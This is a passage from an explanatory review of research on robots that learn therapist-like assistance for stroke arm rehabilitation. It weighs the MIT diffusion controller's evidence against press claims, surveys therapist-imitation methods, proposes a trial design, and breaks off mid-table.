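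Roboticists treat a moving target as a separate problem even in peg insertion. *Vision-Force Admittance Learning for Peg Insertion into a Movable Hole* (2026) describes a system that combines vision with force sensing. In one demonstration, a person moves the hole unpredictably in a plane, and in others the robot recovers after losing track of the target. The MIT controller would probably miss if the hole moved by more than a few millimetres. The analogy to therapy is imperfect because a therapy robot is already attached to the arm and does not have to find it, but the robot still has to respond to movements that were not included in its programmed path.

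Success in therapy also depends on how much of the work the patient does, while the peg task only requires that the peg end up in the hole. The stiff fixed controller never inserted the star peg, but it would probably be very good at moving a passive arm to a target. Ranking controllers by pegs inserted therefore can't predict which would be most useful to a therapist. A more relevant test, without putting anyone at risk, would use a motorised dummy arm that goes limp, helps or jerks on command.

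## Has the system been tested as stroke therapy?

The team has not published a test of the system on anyone who has had a stroke. Its published human data come from eight healthy adults. An operator used the robot to move their arms. The team also reports, without giving figures, that a version built for therapy worked with healthy participants. It is recording therapists in Munich as they treat patients, but the therapists are working by hand.

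### The eight volunteers

Geiger and colleagues worked with four women and four men aged 20 to 64, who weighed between 64 and 91 kg. The volunteers did three exercises from standard stroke therapy protocols: lifting an arm, moving the shoulder, and bringing a hand to the mouth as if eating. They did each exercise with three levels of effort. In the passive condition, they relaxed and let the robot move the arm. In the cooperative condition, they moved along with the robot and tried to minimize the forces between hand and robot. In the mixed condition, the volunteer and the robot shared the work. MIT's ethics committee approved the study, and all the volunteers gave informed consent.

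If each of the 55,838 samples covers 80 milliseconds, the recordings total a little over nine minutes per person. During that time the operator decided where the arm went, and the robot's stiffness stayed at 800 N/m. The team trained the diffusion model on the recordings afterwards, so these sessions did not test it. The only published use of the trained model is on the obstacle course and the pegs.

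A relaxed volunteer's arm is a fair substitute for a patient's limp arm, at least in weight. An adult's arm is roughly 5% of body weight, so these volunteers' arms probably weighed between 3.2 and 4.6 kg. When an arm is stretched out horizontally, a robot holding the hand carries about half the arm's weight, or 16 to 22 newtons. At a stiffness of 800 N/m, that pulls the robot's hand 2 to 3 cm below its target. A paralysed arm of the same size would pull it down by about the same amount, so the model's training data include many examples of this effect.

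Most stroke patients do not have a completely limp arm, though. When a patient tries to raise the upper arm, the elbow may bend by itself. The mixed condition, in which a healthy person contributes half the effort, seems similar, but a healthy person can move smoothly and stop at will. A healthy person may also not relax completely when asked to, and will probably catch the arm if it starts to fall.

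Spasticity is even harder to imitate because nobody can produce the reflex on request. The volunteers could have imitated its effect by pulling against the robot, but none of the three conditions included this. The recordings therefore probably contain few examples of an arm opposing the movement, a situation in which a bad response could hurt someone.

The recordings also contain little fatigue, because they cover only about a minute of each exercise at each level of effort, while a patient may tire over a whole session. The oldest volunteer was 64, and many stroke patients are older.

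The model has to relate force to the stretch of a virtual spring. It did this well enough with unfamiliar pegs that it may also work with unfamiliar arms. The bigger gap is in how the system would respond to changes in the arm, because no recording shows what a skilled person does when an arm suddenly tightens or begins to tire. That information would have to come from somewhere else.

The team could use its existing data to get some idea of how well the model handles arms it wasn't trained on. It could train the model on seven of the eight volunteers, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each person. Because patients differ from the volunteers more than the volunteers differ from one another, large errors would suggest that the model may do poorly on patients too, while small errors would be only mildly reassuring.

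### The unpublished therapy project

The journal paper reports no results from the separate therapy project, which has its own web page. There, *Physics-Informed Diffusion for Physical Therapist-Like Robot Assistance*, by Geiger, Asfour and colleagues, describes a framework "validated with healthy participants" that "achieves therapist-like adaptability". The researchers add that it is moving towards clinical studies with patients who have neurological and orthopaedic impairments.

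Unlike the journal paper, the page describes a robot that assists with arm exercises autonomously and adjusts its support in real time to the person's engagement. If that description is accurate, the team has closed the loop with a human arm, without an operator choosing each movement. This is an important step beyond the training sessions, and work with pegs cannot substitute for it.

However, Geiger and colleagues give no number of participants, no measurements and no comparison with another controller. They label the page "Work in Progress" and promise to release the code on publication. They also leave out the stiffness rule that the robot used. This omission is significant because the rule from the obstacle course would support a weak arm badly, and the journal paper only sketches a replacement.

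To test the "therapist-like" claim, the team could have a therapist and the robot each move the same volunteers through the same exercises. The researchers could then compare the forces on the arm and how quickly those forces changed when the volunteer stopped helping. To test whether the robot keeps people making an effort, the team could compare muscle activity with the adaptive controller and with a fixed stiffness.

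A paper on the therapy work may be on its way. Lachner's website lists "Physics-Grounded Diffusion for Therapist-Like Robot Support in Upper-Limb Stroke Rehabilitation", by Geiger and colleagues with Piazza as second author, as in preparation in 2025. No published version appears to be available as of early December 2026. The website is a poor guide to the paper's progress, because it also lists the journal paper as in preparation. The paper's title is similar to the project page's, which suggests that the page belongs to an earlier version of the same paper, although Piazza is not among the page's authors.

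### The recordings in Munich

MIT News describes an "ongoing clinical study" with Piazza's group and the Pfennigparade centre. Physical and occupational therapists wear force-sensing gloves while they treat patients, and cameras record their movements. The team is using these data to train a new generative model intended to capture how an individual therapist handles patients.

MIT News doesn't report that patients are trying the robot. The term "clinical study" could easily suggest that they are, but it is fair here because researchers also use it for studies that only observe treatment. The recordings could be excellent training data without showing whether robot therapy works.

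MIT News also does not specify that the patients have had strokes. Pfennigparade supports people with disabilities from illness, accidents and congenital conditions, according to *Supporting disabled persons with robotics and AI* (2024), an announcement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), so the recorded patients may well have a mix of conditions. Some of what therapists do, such as taking the weight of a forearm, would carry over between conditions, but the data might include few examples of therapists handling a spastic elbow if few of the patients have one.

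TUM and the Pfennigparade foundation began a three-year collaboration in October 2024, and the foundation provided working space for the researchers. In their first study, the researchers planned to measure muscle signals in two people with spinal cord injuries, to find out whether signals from paralysed muscles could control a wheelchair or another assistive device. TUM does not mention gloves, stroke or Piazza in connection with the collaboration.

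TUM's ethics committee had approved the project that summer, but it is unclear whether the approval covers the glove recordings. In a version of the announcement for a German science news service, TUM (2024) describes the approval as applying to the research collaboration, which could include them. But ethics committees usually approve particular procedures, and filming patients during treatment raises privacy questions that muscle measurements do not. The glove study may have a separate approval.

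MIT News doesn't mention ethics approval or registration for the glove study, the number of therapists or patients, or the outcomes the researchers intend to measure. University announcements often omit such details, so they may still exist. They will matter more once a robot treats patients, because a registered plan would let readers check whether the researchers reported the outcomes they chose in advance.

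Piazza has relevant experience, although her research concentrates on artificial limbs. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Cristina Piazza*, she has designed and run clinical trials with people who have lost a limb. Her group has also studied forces on the hand. TUM's *Guest Talks from MIT* (2024), a page of news from her group, lists a 2023 conference paper on normal and shear forces during grasping, manipulation and social activities.

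Normal and shear forces both matter in therapy. A *normal* force presses into the skin, as when a therapist supports a forearm from below. A *shear* force drags along the skin, as when the therapist holds a patient's wrist and pulls the arm forwards. A glove that measured only pressure would miss much of the shear force. MIT News does not specify which forces the Munich gloves measure.

### From gloves to a robot

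In Munich, unlike in the MIT sessions, the person guiding the arm can feel it, so the recordings are much closer to the skill the team wants the robot to learn.

The published training method needs both the commanded path and the actual path, but the cameras can record only the actual path of the therapist's hand. If the therapist pushes against a stiff elbow and it doesn't move, the gloves measure the force, but no instrument records how far the therapist meant to move it.

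The team will therefore need a different training target. The model could predict the therapist's force directly from the patient's movement. Alternatively, the researchers could estimate how stiffly the therapist held the arm and calculate the intended path from that. If the gloves record 12 newtons, the intended position is 4 cm further on if the therapist's effective stiffness is 300 N/m, but only 2 cm if it is 600 N/m. The researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the force reading alone, so any error in their stiffness estimate would end up in the training data.

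Therapists also use both hands, often one near the elbow and the other at the wrist. The robot in the published work holds the patient's arm at one point. A robot with two arms could reproduce more of what the gloves record, which may be why the team wants one.

### The planned trial

According to Lachner, the team next wants to build models of individual therapists. A long-term study would then test these models on patients whom therapists had already treated by hand. The researchers would have a record of how a therapist treated each patient and could check whether the robot treats that patient much as the therapist did. Strokes also affect people very differently, and comparing each patient with their own earlier results removes much of that variation.

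If every patient has manual therapy first and robot therapy second, the order could also affect the results. Patients early in their recovery may improve whatever the treatment, while patients who have already made the easiest gains may improve less in the second period. Starting half the patients with the robot would solve much of this problem, but therapists have to make the recordings before the robot can learn from them. A separate group that continues with manual therapy would be more practical.

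The other weakness is that the robot would treat patients who were already in its training data. Good results would show only that it can continue one therapist's treatment of a familiar patient, but it must also be able to treat new patients if the aim is to extend therapists' reach. Testing each model on some patients whom its therapist had never treated in the recordings would show whether it can.

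*Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation* (2025), a position paper, argues for robots that preserve a therapist's skilled handling, and calls for clinical studies large enough to confirm the benefits. The necessary size depends on how much patients vary. If improvements on the Fugl-Meyer scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the usual rule of thumb for detecting a 5-point difference between two groups gives 16 × 8² ÷ 5², or about 41 patients per group. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 114 per group, and a single outpatient centre might need a long time to recruit that many.

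TUM's *Regaining mobility quickly after a stroke* (2025) reports that 24 stroke patients at a clinic in Bad Aibling had tested an exoskeleton combined with electrical stimulation of the forearm muscles. This is a different device from a different TUM research group, so its results don't apply to the MIT robot.

### The announcement beside the paper

MIT News and the journal paper differ on several points that a prospective patient would care about:

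| | MIT News | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Two arms | One arm, with two as a future goal |
| Who teaches it | Physical therapists | A teleoperator, not described as a therapist |
| Whom it helps | Stroke patients | Eight healthy adults, in training sessions only |
| What it adjusts to | Each patient's capabilities | Contact with obstacles and pegs |
| Results in therapy | Early experiments show feasibility | None, as therapy is a separate project |

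Most of these differences arise because MIT News describes the published robot, the therapy prototype and the Munich plans as one system, largely in the present tense. The claim about two arms probably has a basis in the laboratory, since a photograph in the MIT School of Engineering's profile shows two people standing between two large robotic arms, and the therapy project may use both. The claim about learning from therapists describes the purpose of the Munich recordings. The operator in the MIT sessions could also have had therapy training, but Geiger and colleagues do not mention any.

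MIT News gives the main qualification in its seventh paragraph, which says that the researchers tested the initial prototype with healthy participants and describes the long-term patient study as a future step. A careful reader would get roughly the right picture, but the headline and opening paragraphs give a different impression by describing a system that supports stroke patients.

Lachner told MIT News that the volunteers' varying effort let the model learn "how robotic assistance should adapt to the patient's active participation". The published method does not support a claim that strong, because the model learned only to reconstruct the operator's commanded path. The data may contain some adaptation if the operator changed that path when a volunteer stopped helping. But nobody marked which responses were good therapy, and a fixed formula, not the model, sets the amount of support based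 on the reconstructed path.

His statement that initial robotic experiments "have already demonstrated the feasibility of this approach" is more modest. It directly follows the description of the Munich recordings, so "this approach" probably means learning from therapists. In engineering, feasibility usually means that the parts work together, for instance that a model trained on such data can control a robot. That could easily be true, and it is sensible to establish this before involving patients. Without a description of the experiments, an outsider can't judge how much they showed.

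Press reports handled the difference unevenly. Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article describes a system that learns "from real therapists" and gives patients the right amount of help, but does not mention the healthy volunteers. MIT News's note on the *Newsweek* article treats the Munich gloves and cameras as part of the finished system, but its quotes from Lachner are more cautious, describing what robotic assistance "will allow" and "a step toward" more accessible rehabilitation.

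Two non-English reports were more careful in their main text. The Spider's Web headline says the robot will replace the physiotherapist's hands, but the Polish article explains that healthy people tried the prototype, that data collection in Munich is under way, and that the obstacle and peg tests took place outside rehabilitation. VietNamNet's *AI học từ chuyên gia vật lý trị liệu* repeats the claim about two arms, but also says that the early tests involved healthy people and that the long-term study with patients is still to come.

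### The route to approval

An ethics committee must judge whether the likely benefits justify the risks before the robot can treat patients in a trial. The tests on eight healthy volunteers do not settle that question, because the volunteers could pull away, report pain and hold up their own arms, which some stroke patients cannot do. The team would normally begin with a few closely supervised patients, set low limits on force and speed, and check for harm before testing whether the therapy helps recovery.

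Testing with patients can be difficult for a university laboratory. In IO+'s *the lab where robots help you walk again*, Marchal-Crespo, co-author of the 2009 review of robot control strategies, says researchers cannot always do it during development. Rehabilitation robots must meet many medical-device standards, and she considers strict compliance a bigger obstacle than the attitudes of patients or companies. As a result, she says, research often fails to reach the people it is for.

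To sell the robot, a manufacturer would need a CE mark in the European Union and would have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's device rules in the United States. This means defining what the robot is for, testing it against safety standards such as IEC 80601-2-78, and supplying clinical evidence suited to the robot's risks and the claims made for it. Claiming that the robot guides arm exercises safely requires less evidence than claiming that it improves recovery. MIT News does not name a company that plans to bring the system to market.

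Letting therapists train their own robots, which Lachner considers a core innovation, would complicate regulatory review. Regulators normally assess a defined product, but each therapist's model would behave somewhat differently, so tests of one would not automatically apply to another. The manufacturer might have to show that the training procedure produces safe models across many therapists, including careless or unusual ones.

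The learned model only influences stiffness, and a conventional controller produces the force. The manufacturer could therefore set fixed limits on force, speed, energy and the rate of stiffness change in that controller. No therapist's recordings could alter those limits, so safety tests of them would apply to every model. The tests would not show whether a particular therapist's model helps patients, and a force limit low enough to protect the most fragile arm might leave the robot too weak to lift a heavy one.

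## Can a robot learn to help as a particular therapist does?

Lachner's plan to model individual therapists depends on an idea that several other laboratories have already tried. They record a person helping someone else move, fit a model to the recording, and check how closely the model reproduces the help. The models now reproduce it fairly closely in laboratory tests, but none of these groups has tested whether a close copy helps patients recover.

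Snyder, Vianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Therapist Policy from Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction*, call the thing to be learned a *therapist policy*. It is a function π that takes the patient's current state and returns the therapist's action:

action = π(state)

In the simplest version, the state is the angle and speed of each of the patient's joints, and the action is the torque the therapist adds at each joint. A complete state would also include where the impairment is, how severe it is, and how the patient feels. A complete action would also include what the therapist says and shows.

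### What the recordings leave out

The forces therapists apply with their hands are hard to measure because they hold patients in many places. Loh and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne, built force sensors into three rigid cuffs on the shoulder, upper arm and forearm of a person playing the patient. The first five pairs of participants could interact freely, but the "therapists" rarely touched the sensors, so the team had to discard the data. Later participants could touch only the cuffs. They said they would rather have supported the elbow during a reach, the wrist when turning the forearm, and the fingertips in fine movements. The gloves in the Munich recordings should avoid this problem because their sensors move with the therapist's hands.

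Therapists also learn about the patient through touch. Baur, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *The "Beam-Me-In Strategy"*, had 15 physical and occupational therapists wear an arm exoskeleton that reproduced the limitations of someone else's arm. The therapists estimated the elbow's range of motion with an average error of 4.9 degrees. One simulated elbow caught at 60 degrees when a therapist stretched it faster than 40 degrees per second, as a spastic elbow might. Fourteen of the 15 therapists rated its resistance correctly.

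A therapist has to move the arm quickly to find such a catch. In a force recording, that test looks like any other push. A robot that copied the push without interpreting the result would stretch a spastic muscle for no reason.

Speech causes a less obvious error. If a therapist says "drop your shoulder" and the patient does so, the sensors record that the posture improved without any force from the therapist. A model trained on these data learns to apply no force in that situation, but a robot that neither speaks nor applies force will not correct the shoulder.

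The model's data also leave out the therapist's reasons. A therapist may stop supporting an arm because the patient can manage alone, because the patient needs a rest, or because the therapist's own hands are tired, and the data contain the same drop in force each time. Asking therapists to comment on video of their sessions could recover some of the reasons, though people can't always explain a skilled movement.

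### Copying an arm therapist's forces

Some researchers have copied quantities that are easier to record than force. Luciani, Roveda and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Learning by Therapists' Demonstrations for an Upper Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, recorded movement paths from five therapists and five exercises. The therapists preferred the resulting paths to those from existing methods. In *A Therapist-Inspired Approach to Stiffness Modulation in Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, Luciani tried to copy stiffness. Three healthy people played the therapist, and the exoskeleton based its elbow stiffness on theirs. It then followed the path about as accurately as when they guided it by hand. The Munich team would need a stiffness estimate of this kind to work out an intended path from glove forces, but a test with three people and no patients is weak evidence for it.

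The simplest way to reproduce a therapist's force is with a look-up table. *Therapists' Force-Profile Teach-and-Mimic Approach for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2024), by Beatrice Luciani and her co-authors, describes one. A therapist moves the patient's arm while the patient wears an exoskeleton, and the software estimates the therapist's torque to within 0.31 newton-metres without a dedicated force sensor. It stores that torque with the exoskeleton's position. When the arm later passes through a similar position, the exoskeleton applies the stored torque. The team tested this on one joint at a time, in simple tasks.

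Loh and colleagues used a version of the table that also includes speed. If a patient's elbow is at 62 degrees and moving at 20 degrees per second, the software searches every stored reading for the closest match, perhaps 60 degrees and 22 degrees per second, and applies the torque recorded at that moment. A filter then smooths the jumps between stored readings.

They compared the table with a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the recordings as overlapping clouds of points, each covering a range of angles, speeds and torques. Given a new angle and speed, the model finds the clouds they probably belong to and averages those clouds' torques.

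The Melbourne version also describes each movement relative to several landmarks, such as the starting position and the cup. If someone moves the cup, the software shifts the clouds that belong to it. Where two landmarks suggest different values, the more consistent one counts for more:

combined value = (m₁ ÷ s₁² + m₂ ÷ s₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₁² + 1 ÷ s₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two suggestions and s₁ and s₂ are their spreads. If one landmark suggests an elbow angle of 40 degrees with a spread of 2, and the other suggests 50 degrees with a spread of 4, the result is 42 degrees.

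The landmarks matter because patients learn more from varied practice than from repeating the same reach. Of the 11 earlier studies that Loh and colleagues list, eight only reproduced conditions that someone had already demonstrated. The other three handled new conditions but learned only the movement, not the force.

The analysis covers 14 physiotherapy students, who worked in twos and swapped roles to give 14 mock therapist-patient pairs. The "patients" acted out a person with a Fugl-Meyer score of 8 reaching for a cup, one with a score of 32 moving food with a spoon, and one with a score of 56 pouring water from a jug. Each task had six variations, such as a nearer or farther cup, and each pair did every variation four times. The team fitted a separate model for each pair on each task, using three repetitions of four variations, or 12 recordings. They tested each model on the held-back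 repetitions and on the two variations not used for fitting.

The researchers scored the models against the range of torques that the same "therapist" applied over the four repetitions. An error of 1 puts the model at the edge of that range.

| | Variations in the training data | New variations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | About 1 or less | Slightly above 1 |
| Time spent within the therapist's range | About 68% | 52–56% |
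| Smaller average error | Look-up table | Gaussian mixture |
| Closer peak torque | Look-up table | Look-up table |

The differences between the two methods were small. The mixture's advantage on new variations is the more useful one, since a robot needs to do more than repeat what a therapist has just done. But its weakness at torque peaks could matter in practice, because the largest torque often comes when the arm most needs holding up.

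If a therapist's torque varies at random from one repetition to the next, a fifth repetition would fall within the range of the first four only 60% of the time. By that standard, the models' 52–56% is only a little below what the therapist would have achieved.

But the test was easier than real use, because Loh and colleagues ran the models on recorded movements, in which a human helper had already brought the arm to each position. A robot that pushes slightly too weakly will leave the arm lower than in any recording. The model then has to respond to a position that its training data covers less well, so its next error may be larger. Tests on recordings can't show whether such errors shrink or build up.

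Both methods also fail to adapt as patients improve. They receive only angles and speeds, which can be the same whether the patient or the therapist lifts the arm, so the model will keep applying the torque that the patient needed on the day of the recording. This amounts to an assist-as-needed rule with no forgetting, and it can encourage the patient to let the robot do the work. MIT's diffusion model also receives the contact force, which helps to distinguish the patient's effort from the therapist's.

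### The Synthetic Therapist

Snyder and colleagues used data from real patients walking, instead of doing arm exercises. The patients had trained in Northwestern's linked leg exoskeletons, where the therapist's hips and knees serve as moving targets for the patient's, much as in impedance control. The idea of the *Synthetic Therapist* is that a model could predict where the therapist's leg would be and use that as the target, so the therapist wouldn't need to wear an exoskeleton. It uses long short-term memory networks, a type of recurrent neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. The networks receive 150 milliseconds of the patient's hip and knee movement and predict the therapist's movement up to 75 milliseconds ahead. Each prediction takes less than 3 milliseconds, fast enough for the exoskeleton's controller.

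The data came from eight people with chronic stroke and one therapist. When the team trained the model on seven patients and tested it on the eighth, the average error was 5.05 degrees in joint angle and 23.2 degrees per second in speed. The angle error ranged from 3.8 to 6.5 degrees across patients. A model trained on some of each patient's data had a slightly lower angle error of 4.3 degrees.

The small difference between 4.3 and 5.05 degrees suggests that the model can work for a new patient. It is less clear whether 5 degrees is accurate enough. At the stiffness settings used with these patients, 49 to 64 newton-metres per radian, an error of 5 degrees changes the torque by about 4 to 6 newton-metres. The force comes from the gap between the therapist's and patient's joints, which averaged less than 4 degrees once the researchers had corrected for differences in timing, so the model's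 error is about as large as the gap.

Comparing the model with a dummy model would help settle this. The dummy would predict that the therapist's leg is always exactly where the patient's leg is, and so would apply no torque. Its error would be more than 4 degrees, because it would also include the timing differences, but it might be close to 5. Snyder and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and without one, a low error in degrees is weak evidence that the model has learned how the therapist helps.

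Snyder and colleagues compressed about 12,000 strides from the same data into a map with two coordinates per joint. For the knee, one coordinate reflected when it bent and the other how far. The therapist's strides fell in different parts of the map with different patients, and even for a patient's two legs, so she was adapting to each patient and not simply walking normally. The map also showed which regions she tended to pull the patient towards. Engineers can inspect a map like this for odd or dangerous responses before any robot acts on them, which is much harder with a neural network alone.

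The team has run the Synthetic Therapist on recorded data and on live data from the exoskeleton, but has not yet reported a training session in which it helped a patient. They plan to test it with the same patients and with new ones.

An earlier project used a diffusion policy to copy a therapist in linked exoskeletons. According to Snyder and colleagues, the policy overfitted, or learned the peculiarities of its training data too closely, because the data came from a single patient. It was also slow to compute. Diffusion could still work for this purpose, since training on more patients would reduce the overfitting and MIT's diffusion model already runs alongside a working robot.

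Diffusion could have an advantage. Suppose a therapist supports a sagging elbow with 4 newton-metres half the time and otherwise waits for the patient to try. A Gaussian mixture used in the Melbourne way would average the two and apply 2 newton-metres, which the therapist never does. A diffusion model can generate one response or the other, but it couldn't learn when waiting is the right choice unless the data contained the reason.

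### Keeping the therapist in the loop

Another approach leaves the decisions to the therapist and uses robots to carry the forces. The position paper *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation* argues for combining robots' strength, repeatability and measurement with therapists' judgement, quick adjustment and company. Its 28 contributors, who include engineers, doctors and physical therapists, warn that with an ordinary therapy robot, a less experienced therapist may end up supervising passively and adjusting a few settings. In the journal version, *Robot-Mediated Physical Human-Human Interaction in Rehabilitation*, Vianello, Short and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the findings so far come largely from pilot studies and conceptual work.

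The linked leg exoskeletons are the most developed example. *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy* (Küçüktabak, Short and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that supplied the Synthetic Therapist's data. The study appeared in *Science Robotics* on 17 June 2026, according to Northwestern University's *New exoskeleton therapy could redefine how stroke survivors relearn to walk* (2026). Eight people who had had a stroke at least three years earlier each attended two sessions at least a week apart. In one session they walked on a treadmill while linked to the therapist, and in the other the same therapist sat in front of them and moved their legs by hand. Half the patients started with each method.

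| Weak leg, average during training | Linked exoskeletons | Therapist's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | 31.7 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Step height | 5.1 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Area enclosed by the ankle's path | 222 cm² | 45 cm² |

(Küçüktabak and colleagues print the step heights as 50.5 and 34.4 cm, but these must be millimetres, as nobody lifts a foot half a metre when walking slowly.)

These differences are large for a group of eight people, and all three are statistically significant. While the robot helped the weak knee swing forward, the patient's own muscles still supplied 58% of the torque. Muscle activity was higher with the exoskeletons than with manual help, but the team measured it in only five patients and the difference was not statistically significant.

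The comparison favoured the exoskeletons in one respect, because these patients could all walk 10 metres independently. Küçüktabak and colleagues note that a therapist would normally give such patients resistance instead of moving their legs by hand. The treadmill ran at 0.2 metres per second, less than half the slowest patient's usual walking speed. The therapist had to walk in an exoskeleton for the whole session, so the method needs two expensive machines and saves no staff time.

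The researchers measured walking during the sessions, not afterwards. A patient in an exoskeleton takes longer steps partly because the exoskeleton moves the leg. The researchers used no clinical scale and say that the effect on recovery is an open question. Northwestern University's announcement nevertheless describes longer and higher steps "after training", and Loh and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of improved recovery. Northwestern reports that the team next plans to study walking over ground, climbing stairs and standing up, across several sessions.

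In *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words*, Luciani, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tried a cheaper arrangement for the arm, with only one exoskeleton. The person in the therapist's role used a handheld device and a virtual-reality headset, which showed a copy of the other person's arm. When the "therapist" grasped the copy at the wrist or elbow, a virtual spring of 80 N/m pulled the real arm towards the handheld device, and the device pushed back on the therapist's hand. This gave the therapist some of the sense of touch that MIT's headset operators lacked.

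Sixteen pairs of healthy young adults used the system to reach five arm poses, such as drinking from a cup. In the comparison condition, one person demonstrated the pose over a webcam. Luciani and colleagues report that haptic guidance saved about 3.8 seconds per pose, from a baseline of about 21 seconds, but this holds only for pairs who had done the webcam condition first. For pairs who began with haptic guidance, it was an estimated 1 second slower under the same statistical model. This suggests that the system works well once people are used to the exoskeleton.

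The team also analysed what the "therapists" said. The share of their sentences that were instructions fell from about 54% to 47%, which would leave more room for encouragement. This result is tentative because the total number of instructions did not fall significantly, and the software that sorted the sentences was right only 75% of the time in its one test.

The people being guided reported less effort with haptic guidance. This could be a problem in therapy, where it may mean that patients are slacking. Luciani and colleagues reply that a therapist can feel how much the patient is doing and choose when to help. That is plausible, but no therapists or patients took part in the test.

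Keeping the therapist in the loop avoids most of the difficulties of copying, because the therapist can talk, change their mind and notice when a patient is tired. Remote control could also save travel, and the virtual springs can reduce strain on the therapist's back. But each patient still needs a therapist's full attention, whereas the main reason for copying a therapist is to let one therapist treat several patients at once.

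### Does a good copy help?

All of the copying experiments treat the therapist's action as the right answer. They measure error as the distance from what the therapist did, so a model that reproduced useless help would score perfectly. The "patients" in the Melbourne experiment were healthy students, so none could have recovered. No one knows which of the therapist's corrections in the Northwestern data did any good.

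In the linked exoskeletons, patients took longer and higher steps with the weak leg than with the strong one. Küçüktabak and colleagues infer that the therapist was deliberately exaggerating the weak leg's movement, which is neither assist-as-needed nor error augmentation. The exaggeration may be a valuable technique that engineers had overlooked, or it may be this therapist's personal habit. It may also be partly an effect of the stroke, which can lengthen the weak leg's steps by itself. The Synthetic Therapist will learn the exaggeration regardless of its cause.

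Testing on a patient left out of the training data doesn't distinguish good technique from one therapist's habits, because the therapist is the same throughout. The researchers would have to record several therapists with the same patients. Responses that most of the therapists share would be more likely to be good technique than those that only one of them makes, although a whole profession can share an ineffective habit. Training a single model on all the recordings could also blend two sound strategies into a poor one.

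A response that helps when a therapist makes it may not help when a robot does. A patient may try harder for a person who is watching, or tense up when a machine takes hold of the arm. The therapist and patient were also talking while the therapist applied force. If the patient lifted the arm because the therapist said "now you", the timing of the force that followed is hard to understand without the words.

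Therapists' skills are a sensible starting point because engineers have no proven formula for the right amount of help. If ordinary therapy works, and its benefit comes from the physical help therapists give with their hands, a faithful copy would let patients have more of it. The second condition is the doubtful one. Loh and colleagues suggest that robots have not clearly outperformed ordinary therapy in trials because they lack the personal interaction between therapist and patient. Another possible explanation is that the exact pattern of force matters little as long as the patient practises, in which case a better copy would make little difference.

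Therapists can also correct a robot that has learned to help in the wrong way or hasn't adjusted to a patient's progress. *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of linked robot arms that allow this. The therapist's robot replays the patient's recent movements, and the therapist pushes it only where the movement needs to change. If the push exceeds a threshold, the software adds a point for the path to pass through, and the path bends towards it in the next round of exercise. The rest of the path keeps the patient's own way of moving. This method needed less corrective force and gave smoother movement than two existing methods. Unlike the MIT controller, it changes the robot's path rather than its stiffness.

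Robots can be re-taught quickly. In *Robotics for Occupational Therapy* (2021), an occupational therapist used tens of seconds of teleoperation data to teach a humanoid robot to lead arm exercises with six people who had had strokes. The Melbourne mixture model takes two to four minutes to train on an ordinary computer, so a therapist could update it during a session. Scheduled updates would largely address the concern about patients who improve, but not the concern about habits, because therapists will only correct what looks wrong to them.

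The most convincing reply is that researchers can judge a model by how well patients recover. If patients recover better, it hardly matters whether the robot copied the therapist's reasons or even the therapist's forces. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that imitation is valuable in itself. Copying a therapist becomes one way to choose a robot's settings, and researchers have to compare it with a simple forgetting rule that needs no recordings.

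### A trial to separate imitation from benefit

A good test of whether a robot has learned to help as a particular therapist does would give every patient the same robot and change only the model that controls it. This would be better than comparing a therapist-trained robot with ordinary therapy, which couldn't isolate the effect of the therapist's training because the use of a robot, the number of repetitions and the amount of human contact would all differ too.

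Several therapists would first record sessions with all their patients. The researchers would then match patients of the same therapist who have similar arms and Fugl-Meyer scores, and assign each patient at random to one of three groups:

- **Own model.** The robot uses a model of the therapist's help to that patient.
- **Swapped model.** The robot uses a model of the same therapist's help to the matched patient.
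- **Standard rule.** The robot uses an assist-as-needed controller with forgetting.

All groups would do the same number of movements under the same limits on force and speed. Therapists would repeat the recordings with all patients every two weeks, so that the models stay current and no group gets more hands-on treatment. Neither the patients nor the staff running the sessions would know which model was in use.

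The researchers would separately measure how closely the robot imitates the therapist and how much patients benefit. To measure imitation, they could compare the robot's forces with the therapist's in a live session, including when the patient stops helping. To measure benefit, assessors who don't know which group each patient was in would test impairment on the Fugl-Meyer scale and how well patients can use the arm in everyday tasks. They would do this without the robot present, at the end of treatment and again three months later.

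| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own model does best | Fitting the help to the patient matters |
| Own and swapped models do equally well, and better than the rule | The therapist's general style helps, but the personal fit adds little |
| All three do equally well | The practice matters more than the pattern of help |
| The standard rule does best | The models copy help that patients would be better off without |

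The third result would be informative only if the live sessions had shown that the robot imitated the therapists. Otherwise, the "own" model might have failed because it imitated them poorly.

The main obstacle is the number of patients a trial would need, because two controllers on the same robot will probably differ less in their effects than a robot and no treatment. Detecting a 3-point difference on the Fugl-Meyer scale would take an estimated 114 patients per group, as calculated earlier, or 342 for the three groups. A smaller study could first test all three controllers on the same patients on different days, to check whether they produce different amounts of muscle activity. If they don't, the large trial would probably not be worth running.

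## Do stroke patients recover better with robots than with ordinary therapy?

On average, patients who train with a robot recover slightly more arm movement than patients who get other treatment. The difference is usually too small to notice, and trials have mostly failed to show that robot training lets patients do more with the arm. This evidence comes from other robots, since nobody has published a trial of the new MIT system in stroke patients. The two best-known trials used MIT-MANUS, the earlier robot from Hogan's laboratory.

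### Impairment, capacity and daily activities

*Impairment* is a fault in the movement itself, such as an elbow that bends whenever the patient raises the upper arm. *Arm capacity* is what a patient can do with the arm in standardised tasks, such as picking up a block. *Daily activities* include washing and dressing, which a patient may manage with the other hand. A patient can therefore improve on one of these measures but not the others.

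Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, give the range of each scale and the smallest change that matters to patients:

| Scale | What it measures | Range | Smallest important change |
|---|---|---|---|
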